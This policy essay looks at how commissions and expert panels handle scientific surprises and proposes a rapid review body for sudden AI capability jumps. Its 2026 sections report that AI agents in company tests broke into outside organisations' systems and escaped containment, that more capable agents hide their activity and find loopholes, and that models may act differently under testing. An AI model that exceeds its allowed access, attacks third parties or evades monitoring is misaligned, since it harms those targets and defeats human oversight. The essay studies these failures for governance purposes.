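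Tama's best evidence that a commission can cause a change is a single case. After the United States failed to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, President Bush appointed a commission that made 74 proposals in March 2005. Tama reports in *Terrorism and National Security Reform* that Bush told agency heads to explain to his homeland security adviser how they would carry out each one. The adviser met them often and pressed them on the proposals they resisted, including a new national security branch in the FBI, which the bureau's director opposed. Officials told Tama that the White House had not considered so large a change before the report and that it would not have happened without it. Testimony from opponents is more convincing than a high score from a commission's members, because opponents have little reason to exaggerate its power over them.

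The scores are less reliable. The number of interviews per commission ranged from two to twenty, with a median of six. Loch Johnson, a reviewer who had worked for a 1996 intelligence commission, noted that his commission scored 2.78 while a 2000 commission on terrorism scored 3.08. Yet by Tama's own account, the government had adopted none of the terrorism commission's main proposals after a year and a half. Johnson had an interest in the comparison, but the terrorism commission's higher score is still odd.

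Adoption is also a lenient test, because a reform can be adopted without working or being carried out properly. Amy Zegart found that agencies had implemented very little of the advice of 1990s intelligence commissions. Tama replied that implementation usually happens after a commission has disbanded, and that most of Zegart's commissions had no crisis to help them. An older study by Thomas Wolanin falls between the two. He traced 99 American commissions and found that the government had acted on an important recommendation from about half of them.

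It is unclear how far this applies to scientific surprises. Tama defined a crisis as a disaster or a government scandal, and Dolly was neither. His sample also excluded permanent advisory boards such as the NSABB, panels appointed by the academies and anything outside the United States. He expects commissions on domestic subjects to follow the same pattern, but notes that security reforms are easier to pass because they rarely affect most citizens directly. Germline editing and cloning also provoke religious and moral opposition, unlike a reorganisation of the FBI.

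The finding about narrow tasks transfers better in one respect, because it rests partly on how easily members can agree. But a narrow task does not guarantee success. The cloning commission had a narrow question, an executive convener and a public alarm, yet the law it recommended did not pass. The September 2001 commission had a broad task from Congress and ranked first.

Expertise may also matter more in science than Tama found it did in security. Politicians can judge whether to merge two offices, but they could not have decided which bacteria were weak enough for a recombinant DNA experiment.

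### Planning for the years after the report

Most officials who adopted advice in these cases already had the power and money to act on it. NIH attached the recombinant DNA guidelines to its own grants, and later did the same with parts of the cloning commission's work. WHO could open a pilot registry itself. The advice that stalled needed a vote in Congress or a new international body, or had no one assigned to carry it out. Scientists and agencies also accepted rules that let work continue more readily than rules that stopped it.

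The advice that agencies adopt most easily is often what they were about to do anyway, so a commission should not limit its recommendations to what agencies will accept. Before the report comes out, the staff should ask each agency in writing what it already plans to do. Comparing those answers with what the agency does two years later would give a better estimate of the commission's effect than citations or interviews, and would take almost no work.

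If a recommendation needs a law, the commission should supply a draft and find a legislator to sponsor it. Tama agrees with his reviewers that a proposal needs a champion inside government, though the champion may appear late. He also found that journalists and lawmakers rarely discuss more than a handful of a commission's recommendations, so the summary should put the few most important ones first. Gray's survey suggests that the commission's members also need to care about a recommendation's subject. The National Commission's three clearest failures were all on subjects that were outside its main work and of little interest to its members.

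The convener can promise in the charge to answer every recommendation publicly within, say, 90 days, giving reasons for any it rejects. To keep pressure on the agencies, one senior official can then ask each for its plan and keep asking, as under Bush in 2005. This works only while the president or minister cares, so an outside group should also keep a public scorecard, with stricter categories than "some activity", such as whether the agency has issued the rule or spent the money. The group should start when the report appears, not 14 months later.

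Someone also has to argue for the report. Harold Brown, who led the 1996 intelligence commission, admitted to Tama that its members "didn't make a big push". Members of the September 2001 commission campaigned for their proposals and continued with private money after the commission closed. A rapid commission's budget should therefore cover the chair and one or two staff for a year after delivery. The President's Commission's last report, *Summing Up* (1983), reviewed the status of its earlier recommendations, and any standing body could do this every year.

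Some good advice will still fail at first. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Few people took notice until the attacks that September. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002, after a senator had called the two chairmen to testify and based a bill on their main proposal. The NSABB's 2007 framework was also taken up only after a delay. A commission can prepare for this by leaving its draft rules, evidence and contact list with a named office, which should reopen them at the next surprise.

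## How expert bodies responded to the AI surprises of 2026

When an AI surprise came in July 2026, two international panels already had their members, which had not been true for any of the five surprises in biology. The UN General Assembly had voted that February to appoint the members of a scientific panel on AI (Euronews, 2026), and the European Commission had appointed another panel on 1 June. WHO had needed 81 days just to name its genome editing committee, so both AI panels had a large head start by comparison.

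On 21 July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (OpenAI, 2026; Fatimah, 2026). AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little human direction. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before. According to The Decoder, a news site, OpenAI took at least a week after the agents first misbehaved to realise that its own models were responsible.

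Anthropic also said that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. The UN panel concentrated on the incident OpenAI had disclosed, while the EU panel looked at such incidents more generally.

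| Date in 2026 | Days from disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 8 | OpenAI names two outside research groups to examine the agents' behaviour |
| 2 August | 12 | The EU gains power to enforce its rules on the most capable models |
| 26 August | 36 | The outside investigators and OpenAI publish separate reports |
| 21 September | 62 | The UN panel publishes its first thematic brief |
| 9 October | 80 | The EU panel holds a special meeting |
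| 23 November | 125 | The EU panel meets again and discusses the scope of its first projects |
| 6 December | 138 | The European Commission is still assessing the companies' answers |

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI, which had caused the incident, also convened the first outside review of it. Three days after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives wanted more details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. The following week it brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

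METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually open about its own terms. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI limited their review to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, and its own investigation and planned fixes. The reviewers could therefore describe what the agents had done, but could not judge how well the company had supervised them. As with the 2019 panels, which nobody had asked to investigate the gene-edited twins, the most awkward questions were left to the people with the most reason to avoid them.

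The original plan allowed only two days on site. The investigators gave OpenAI a private report with questions about how it had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back. When they pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set. By the end they had more than a thousand transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. That was so many that they had to use AI agents for much of the analysis, though they said these were often unreliable. Sending the convener early drafts that list what is missing seems to be a good way to get more evidence, at least from a convener who wants the review to look credible.

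METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the review. METR stated on the first page that, except in places marked in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Any panel that works with confidential evidence could include a similar statement. The bird flu board published nothing comparable about the secret briefing it received in 2012.

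The investigators also admitted that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings, but an evaluator who depends on companies' invitations will find it hard to be as blunt as an accident investigator who can demand records. According to The Decoder, METR called for independent investigations into the root causes of such misbehaviour after the incident, so it evidently saw the problem.

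OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR had not seen it beforehand and did not check its claims. Forlini (2026) wrote in the *Fortune* article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

### The UN panel's first brief

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel laureate. The panel writes annual reports on civilian AI that have to be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. It can also publish short thematic briefs between reports.

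The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published an advance unedited version of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* 26 days after METR's report. The panel drew on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research. It concluded that more capable agents are better at finding loopholes and hiding what they do, and that stopping the agents in these cases did not prove that people could control stronger ones. It declined to estimate the likelihood or timing of a severe loss of control.

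In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions researchers had long warned about had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what people intended), the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. The panel described how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage danger, for instance by reporting incidents and inviting independent scrutiny, but it made no recommendations and left governments to choose.

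This is the closest thing so far to a test of a standing international body, and the UN panel responded quickly, whereas WHO's committee did not meet until day 113. But the comparison favors the UN panel, because WHO's committee agreed on advice at its first meeting and the UN panel did not have to agree on any. The UN panel had first met only on 3 March, 140 days before the disclosure, so it was about as new as Clinton's bioethics commission had been when the news of Dolly arrived.

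The panel was also fast because METR had already investigated. The brief therefore has the same limits as METR's investigation, including the dates OpenAI chose and the questions it excluded. The panel could not have removed these limits because it has no power to request anything from a company.

In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, Oweke explains how the panel's design allowed it to respond quickly. The UN's climate panel takes six or seven years to produce each assessment, and governments help set its questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries. Governments have no such role in the AI panel, and its briefs get less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says that governments could not agree on detailed principles and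 adopted a vague resolution instead. The panel has to write its own rules for handling conflicts of interest, reviewing drafts and making decisions.

### What the critics said, and the panel's answers

On 6 October, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel had blamed the model for a company's failures. In their view, the system worked as built. They said harmful shortcuts followed because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, took away the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced few rules. They also asked why the panel had chosen this incident for its first brief rather than treating it as an ordinary failure of secure design and oversight.

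The panel had answered part of this in advance. In its brief, it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". In its press release, it says the immediate lesson is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity. The explanation in the brief may also have been a response to *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026), which complained on 16 July that the definition of AI in the panel's preliminary report left out the people who build it.

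Tucker and colleagues reply that the panel did not keep to its own explanation. They quote a passage in which agents "willingly" risk their reward for the benefit of the group, and object to reading an agent's written reasoning as if a mind had produced it. Their criticism of the wording is fair, especially since diplomats will quote the document. Their argument that nothing went wrong with the system is weaker. The panel uses "misaligned" to mean a system that pursues what its training rewarded against the wishes of the people running it, so a system can behave as it was trained to and still be misaligned.

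The dispute matters more for remedies. Tucker and colleagues think holding companies liable is a sufficient, well-tested response that doesn't rely on contested predictions of catastrophe. The panel also discussed liability, but said it is hard to prove causation, define reasonable care, and cover losses too large for one firm to pay. Liability would give OpenAI a reason to contain its tests better, but it would do little about an agent that hides its activity so well that nobody can trace the damage.

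Their last complaint is about the "structural opacity" of the panel itself. Oweke's account gives this some support, because a panel that writes and administers its own rules has nobody to check them. Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. On 25 September, four days after the brief appeared, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

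The panel's general defence is that its members serve as individuals, the secretariat does not direct their work, and the UN does not approve their findings. This protects them from governments and UN officials, but not from donors. It is also unclear which way a donor would push the findings. Someone who hoped to profit from OpenAI would presumably have wanted a more reassuring brief. Tucker and colleagues would answer that alarming stories about powerful models are good publicity for the companies that make them. The acknowledgement does not prove that anyone changed a finding, but the panel's defence would be stronger if the panel had published its members' interests and its rules for handling them alongside the brief.

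### The EU panel and its rules

The EU's panel formally advises a regulator, the AI Office. This is the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out how the panel works.

| | UN panel | EU panel |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 members | Up to 60, all of them appointed |
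| Who appoints | UN General Assembly | European Commission |
| Evidence | Published research and disclosures | The same, plus company information that the Commission demands on its behalf |
| Product | Annual reports and briefs, without recommendations | Advice to the AI Office, and qualified alerts |
| Who must respond | Nobody | The AI Office, within two weeks of a complete alert or information request |
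| Conflicts of interest | No procedure in the founding resolution | No job or contract with an AI provider that could affect independence, and public declarations of interest |

A qualified alert is a formal warning about a general-purpose model. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the legal test for a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company. At least a simple majority of the panel, currently 31 of 60 members, must vote for it.

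The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, which include demanding documents and evaluating the model itself. If it decides not to, it closes the alert, and the panel cannot force it to act. The two weeks start only when the alert is complete, and the office can delay the start by asking for more information.

Requesting information from a company takes fewer votes. A member whom the Commission has put in charge of a particular task can make the request with the support of a third of the panel, or 20 members. The member must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office again has two weeks to respond, and it can refuse.

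If the office agrees, only the member in charge and two or so contributors may see what the company sends. This protects trade secrets, but it could cause the same problem the American biosecurity board had with its classified briefing. If an alert depended on those documents, most of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust colleagues who had read them.

In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that the Commission would use the panel's alerts to watch general-purpose models for a year, until the Commission's full powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the panel's members until June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to send alerts for ten of those twelve months.

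### From the special meeting to the questions

The EU panel was seven weeks old when OpenAI made its disclosure. On 9 October the panel met Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's head of technology policy, to discuss incidents in which companies had lost control of models. The Commission said the agenda also covered whether people can still monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

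Virkkunen told the panel that the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information to the makers of the world's most advanced models, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether the companies run models in environments that the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged the documents insufficient.

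The panel then helped write the questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every time a model had breached containment, whether any of these breaches had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

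This contribution was modest but useful. The first question in particular fills a gap in METR's review, which covered only one incident and the period OpenAI had selected. Unlike the bird flu board of 2012, the EU panel can help a regulator demand an answer, though the public may not see it.

The panel has probably not issued a qualified alert, since neither the Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings nor press coverage up to 6 December 2026 mentions one. An alert would have been most useful in August, when the AI Office had just received its powers. A majority vote by the panel soon after METR's report would have obliged the office to decide on a response in September, before it sent its formal requests in October. By the time the panel met on 9 October, the Commission was already asking questions, so an alert had less to add. Both bodies were probably still getting organised in August.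 The panel had not yet met in person, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) describes how small the office's evaluation unit was when the powers began.

Another obstacle is that the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers argue that the exemption covers the tests in which both companies' agents escaped. OpenAI has said that the most capable model involved was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports another view, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Formal investigations could begin in December or January. The panel's alerts cover any general-purpose model that endangers the EU, but if the exemption protects a company's internal tests, the AI Office may be able to do little about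 an alert concerning those tests.

Three policy organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell want the Commission to move faster. In an open letter described by Uuk, they asked EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding rules depend on what the companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check these declarations.

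The reviews also shared people. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU one. Hjalmar Wijk, one of METR's two investigators at OpenAI, is also a member of the EU panel. In March, the Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR and other specialists to help its regulators spot signs of models escaping human oversight. Few people have this expertise, and nothing suggests that any of them broke a rule. But METR, the UN panel and the EU panel share members and rely heavily on the same investigation, so their agreement about the incident does not amount to three independent opinions.

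### Reviewers with access, and officials with power

METR had deeper access at Anthropic that autumn but more difficulty publishing its findings. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, used the company's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

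Readers therefore have to accept METR's estimate largely on trust. Despite the redactions, METR did criticise Anthropic, saying that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its own safety policy, based on what it expected from future models. The company may have been planning the announcement before METR reported. METR said that the redactions at OpenAI, by contrast, removed little that mattered. Each company decides how much access to give an evaluator for each review, and the terms of one review do not bind the next company.

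The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, already had test results before the July incident. In its disclosure, OpenAI cited them as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved, could sustain long and complicated cyber operations. On 1 December the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) that the two newer OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

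The institute noted that the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The result is evidence of what the models can do, though a company with alert defenders would be a harder target. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber risk. A body like this can warn a government about a capability before it causes an accident, which none of the biology panels could do, but it does not decide whether a company may release a model.

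The US government acted without waiting for a panel's report. On 12 June 2026, more than five weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. An executive order that month had called only for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), called the result a licensing system in practice.

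The withdrawal lasted 19 days, and no expert body in this field could have forced the company to comply with one. Clinton's 1997 funding ban was also an order, but he had already asked a commission to give public advice within 90 days. In early November, The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell what evidence would lead to another withdrawal, or what a company would have to show to end one.

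### California's working group

An earlier American example is closer to the commissions in biology. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill that would have required safety measures from developers of the largest AI models. He asked a group of academics to help the state find a better approach. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. No sudden advance in AI capabilities had prompted the request, and the group took nearly nine months. It published a draft in March 2025, invited comments and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June.

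The group recommended that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, and that the law protect employees who raise concerns. It also argued for outside evaluation of models. Scott Wiener, the senator who had written the vetoed bill, was already sponsoring a narrower one and expanded it to reflect the group's work. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

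The cloning commission also had a president willing to send its bill to Congress, but Congress did not agree on the details. California's group had a governor who wanted a law he could sign and a sponsor, Wiener, whose earlier, more demanding bill had failed. The report's contribution is hard to judge because Wiener had proposed protections for employees before it came out. Its clearest influence was probably on the parts of the law about published safety plans and incident reports.

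Large developers now have to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The legislature did not require outside evaluation, so a company in California that has an accident during testing can still choose whether to give evaluators such as METR access.

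## Designing a rapid commission for sudden AI capability jumps

The outside reviews of 2026 depended on choices that companies and officials made after each surprise, such as which dates reviewers could ask about and when a panel would first meet. A government could make most of these choices in advance. The biology cases offer precedents for nearly every part of such a plan, but it must also account for conditions that the earlier commissions did not face.

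### How AI differs from the biology cases

A few companies hold most of the evidence. According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), private firms produced 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, and government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. In the biology cases, scientists usually disclosed the disputed work in a journal, a manuscript or a talk. An AI company may keep its most capable system to itself for months, leaving outsiders unaware that there is anything to review. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which makes any result harder to check.

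Another problem is that a developer cannot take back a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, after publishing them. It also cannot see how people use them, and users can remove the safeguards. The 1976 guidelines could require bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, but no developer can build an equivalent safeguard into a model that people download.

NIH could enforce its recombinant DNA rules because it paid for most of the research, but AI has no such funder. The nearest substitute for that leverage may be control over computing power. The United States hosts about 75 per cent of the capacity of the 500 largest known AI clusters, and the three biggest cloud providers reportedly have more than 60 per cent of the world market. A government could ask those providers to temporarily limit the computing power they supply, although this would do little to restrain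 a developer that owns its data centres.

### How much changes during a review

The subject also changes while the commission is studying it. In the UN panel's chart, the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every 6.6 months over the longer record and every 4.6 months since October 2024. METR developed the measure, which rates a task by the time a human expert would need for it.

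The cloning commission reported 105 days (3.45 months) after the news of Dolly. That is 0.49 of a doubling if task length doubles every seven months (3.45 ÷ 7), and 0.86 if it doubles every four (3.45 ÷ 4). Task length would grow by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8, so a system that could do eight-hour tasks at the start would have a successor that could do tasks of 11 to 15 hours by the time of the report. The table repeats the calculation for other review lengths.

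| Review | Length | Doublings | Eight-hour tasks become |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short provisional answer | 30 days | 0.14 to 0.25 | 9 to 9.5 hours |
| Cloning report, 1997 | 105 days | 0.5 to 0.9 | 11 to 15 hours |
| Synthetic genome report, 2010 | 210 days | 1 to 1.7 | 16 to 26 hours |
| WHO's genome editing report, 2021 | 31 months | 4.4 to 7.8 | 170 to 1,700 hours |

The last figure is between a month and most of a year of full-time work. A commission that took as long as WHO's would be advising on systems that nobody could have tested when it began.

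This calculation assumes a steady trend, but progress arrives in steps, with each new model. A panel might see no change for two months and then find its draft out of date in a day. The trend may also change. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as plausible that progress before 2030 will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests acceleration. If the 4.6-month doubling time halved, a 105-day review would span about 1.5 doublings. Software tasks are also only a rough guide to danger in other fields, such as biology.

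Events in 2026 moved at least this fast. OpenAI disclosed the July incident, and 133 days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer models had solved the simulated network that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, had failed to solve in every attempt.

A commission should therefore give advice about an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network unaided, rather than about a named model. It should test the newest systems it can get shortly before it votes. Its report also needs an expiry date. At the faster rate, six months is about one and a half doublings, so a convener should not rely on advice older than that unless someone has rechecked it.

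### Two bodies that could start quickly

The US National Academies showed in 2020 how fast a panel can answer narrow questions. On 28 February, Kearney (2020) announced in *White House Requests National Academies Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases* that the White House wanted a committee that could respond to COVID-19 questions on short notice. The committee first met on 11 March and three days later published its first "rapid expert consultation", on whether severe illness among young adults in Italy meant that the pattern of the disease had changed. The next day it published another, on how long the virus survives on surfaces and how long people carry it before they feel ill.

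Harvey Fineberg, who chaired the committee, writes in his preface to the National Academies' *Standing Committee on Emerging Infectious Diseases and 21st Century Health Threats* that it produced 11 consultations in its first month. Each still went through outside review, on an accelerated schedule. Fineberg called each one a "snapshot" of what people knew then, and on 27 March the committee updated an answer about surfaces that it had given twelve days earlier. Officials could also question experts by telephone, which was even faster but gave the public less to check.

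The National Academies (2022) annual report lists 27 committee members and 15 consultations up to January 2021, so only four of the consultations came after the first rush. The committee used publicly available evidence, and scientists around the world were publishing data on the virus. The data on an unreleased AI model, however, may be on one company's computers.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia had much better access. NASA lost contact with the shuttle at 8:59 a.m. on 1 February 2003 and activated the board at 10:30 that morning. It could act that quickly because it had written a plan after the Challenger accident, with a draft charter and a list of seven seats. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the seats were assigned to holders of particular posts, such as the heads of safety for the US Air Force and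 Navy. NASA filled the one vacant seat and named a chairman the same day. The board met the next evening and started work the following morning.

NASA officials locked the doors of Mission Control while flight controllers copied the mission data and gave statements. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB) Charter* (2003), as published by SpaceRef, allowed the board to impound property and records, issue interim reports and decide when to publish. The board could not use the investigation to assign legal blame.

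The board found the advance charter inconsistent and doubted that it guaranteed independence from NASA, whose own conduct was under investigation. *Columbia Timeline*, from Space.com, reports that Democrats in Congress were also pressing for more outside voices. On 18 February, NASA signed a third draft that gave the board its own staff, budget and records and let members publish minority reports. A charter for an AI commission could include those terms from the start and save 17 days.

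Even so, NASA owned the shuttle, the data and most of the evidence, and had promised to cooperate, whereas a government that convened an AI commission would own none of the models.

### Starting a review

The convener has to decide in advance what counts as a surprise. There are three obvious triggers, and each misses something.

| Trigger | What speaks for it | What it misses | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
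| An outside test result | Can come before anyone is hurt | Models the testers have not seen, or that hold back in tests | The UK institute's network tests |
| An incident | Hard to dispute | Any danger that has not yet caused harm | The Columbia charter, which covered deaths, serious injuries and events of great public interest |
| A company's own safety threshold | The company sees the evidence first | Whatever the company chose not to measure | Anthropic's November 2026 announcement |

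The UN panel notes that developers define their own thresholds without outside verification, so a company could avoid a review by setting its threshold high. Any of the three triggers should therefore be enough to start a brief check, and the bar for each should be low. For test results, a workable bar is a system that completes tasks twice as long as the trend predicts, or that succeeds at a dangerous task every earlier system had failed. A model that completes sixteen-hour tasks when the trend predicts eight is four to seven months ahead of the trend.

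A minister or regulator can activate a commission fastest, as Clinton and NASA did, but might prefer not to when a review would embarrass the government or a favoured company. Panel members can start without permission, as members of the EU panel can when preparing an alert, though they may lack staff and legal powers. A company can offer access at once, as OpenAI did when it invited METR, but then it chooses the dates. Either the responsible official or a third of the panel should probably be able to start a review. A company could ask for one without any say over the charge. If the official declines, they should publish the reason within 72 hours.

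### Members, models and records

The Columbia board's initial seats were filled by post, so nobody could pick those members after the accident to suit a conclusion. But the first list was heavy with military officers and officials, and the board soon added a retired company head, two professors of physics and aeronautics, a space historian and Sally Ride, the first American woman in space. A large pool, like the 27 members in 2020 or the EU panel's 60 and its reserve list, covers more subjects but makes it harder to find a majority quickly. A panel assembled from scratch can be chosen to fit the surprise exactly, but as the WHO committee showed, assembling it may take months.

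A commission for AI could have nine core members, each appointed because of the post they hold, and a pool of about forty specialists. The posts might include a senior aviation accident investigator, the head of a national cyber defence centre and the chief tester at an AI security institute. Everyone should declare their interests and obtain security clearance beforehand. Three core members could be on call each month.

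Access is the part of the design that needs a law. Under a voluntary arrangement, the company may be generous with access because it wants a credible review, but it can stop at any point. A regulator can demand documents on the panel's behalf, as in the EU, but this takes weeks longer and fewer people can read them. Direct powers like those of the Columbia board are fastest, but companies would fight them hardest in court. A sensible compromise would require the company to preserve records from the moment of notice and let the panel test the model on the company's premises, while the company keeps the weights.

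The law should also define what "access" includes. The minimum is questioning a model through its ordinary interface. Reviewers may also need its written reasoning, its training records, and its internal activity while it works. The UN panel notes that some methods for detecting dishonesty require access to this internal activity, which outsiders rarely get.

The Columbia board had two practices worth copying. It sent NASA more than 600 written requests on a standard form, and the member who made each request either signed off on the answer or sent the request back. It also promised witnesses confidentiality so that they could admit mistakes without fearing for their jobs, and allowed only its 13 members and a few staff to read the statements. Employees of an AI company may be the only people who know that a test was badly run, so they need the same promise.

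### Interim measures

A pause on release is the obvious interim step, with precedents in the voluntary pause of 1974 and Clinton's funding ban. Scientists who trust one another can agree to a pause in days. AI companies compete for customers and investors, so one company's promise to pause may not last unless the others make it too. A government order, like the Commerce Department's in June 2026, can bind unwilling companies, but outsiders may not know what would end the order.

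As with any pause, a commission should keep the hold narrow, set an end date and exempt tests of safeguards. It should also say whether the hold covers use inside the company. The UN panel cites a report that developers use AI to generate 75 per cent of their new code, so a model that customers never see may still be helping to build the next one.

If the weights are already public, a hold on release achieves nothing. The useful interim measure is then to protect likely targets, for instance by warning hospitals and power companies and helping them fix the flaws the model can exploit.

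### Provisional advice, secrets and follow-through

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board issued preliminary recommendations on 17 April, 27 June and 1 July, before publishing its final report in August, according to its *Board Recommendations* (2003). At one briefing, published by SpaceRef, a speaker for the board explained, "We are not interested in surprising NASA at the end." Early advice may prove wrong, as the bird flu board's did, but a panel can reduce that risk by releasing only the findings on which it has finished work.

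The first of those recommendations also shows how wording can encourage follow-through. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) asked NASA to develop and carry out a full inspection plan for certain wing parts "prior to return to flight". NASA wanted to fly again, so it cared about that deadline. An AI commission can do the same by tying its advice to the next release, the next large training run or the end of a hold. The other tools are a promise by the convener to respond publicly, which relies on political interest lasting, and an outside scorecard, which can embarrass officials but not compel them.

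The panel could publish everything it learns, secrets included. It could also let the company decide what to remove, or give that decision to somebody else. Full publication is best for trust but could teach readers how to carry out an attack. METR's autumn review at Anthropic showed the problem with leaving the choice to the company. A better rule would let the company propose cuts and have a judge or a senior official outside the regulator decide. The commission should state in the public version which conclusions rest on withheld evidence, and release that evidence once the danger has passed, such as when operators have repaired the flaws. Columbia's final charter provided for Congress, the White House, NASA, the public and the astronauts' families to receive the report at the same time, so that nobody could soften it in advance.

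### A worked schedule

Suppose a company tests an unreleased model on a simulated water utility, and the model takes control of the network without human help in seven out of ten attempts. No earlier model had ever taken control of it. The company's safety policy treats this result as crossing a threshold, and the company tells the government the same day.

| Day | Step | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|
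| 0 | An official orders the company to preserve logs, transcripts and model versions | Routine deletion can destroy records within days |
| 1 | The three on-call members begin a check | The Columbia board met on the day after the accident |
| 3 | They close the case or activate the commission, and publish the reason | Long enough to repeat a few test runs, too short for lobbying |
| 4 | A hold begins on release and on unsupervised internal use, ending on day 104 | The hold should rest on the check and outlast the report by two weeks |
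| 7 | The convener publishes the charge, its exclusions and the members' interests; testing starts at the company | Members have already declared their interests, so only conflicts with this company need checking |
| 14 | One page of provisional advice, with confidence levels and a list of what would change it | The COVID-19 committee published its first answer 15 days after the White House request became public |
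| 30 | A public hearing, and any finished recommendations for water companies | Defenders need time to act |
| 45 | Evidence closes | Half the time remains for drafting and argument |
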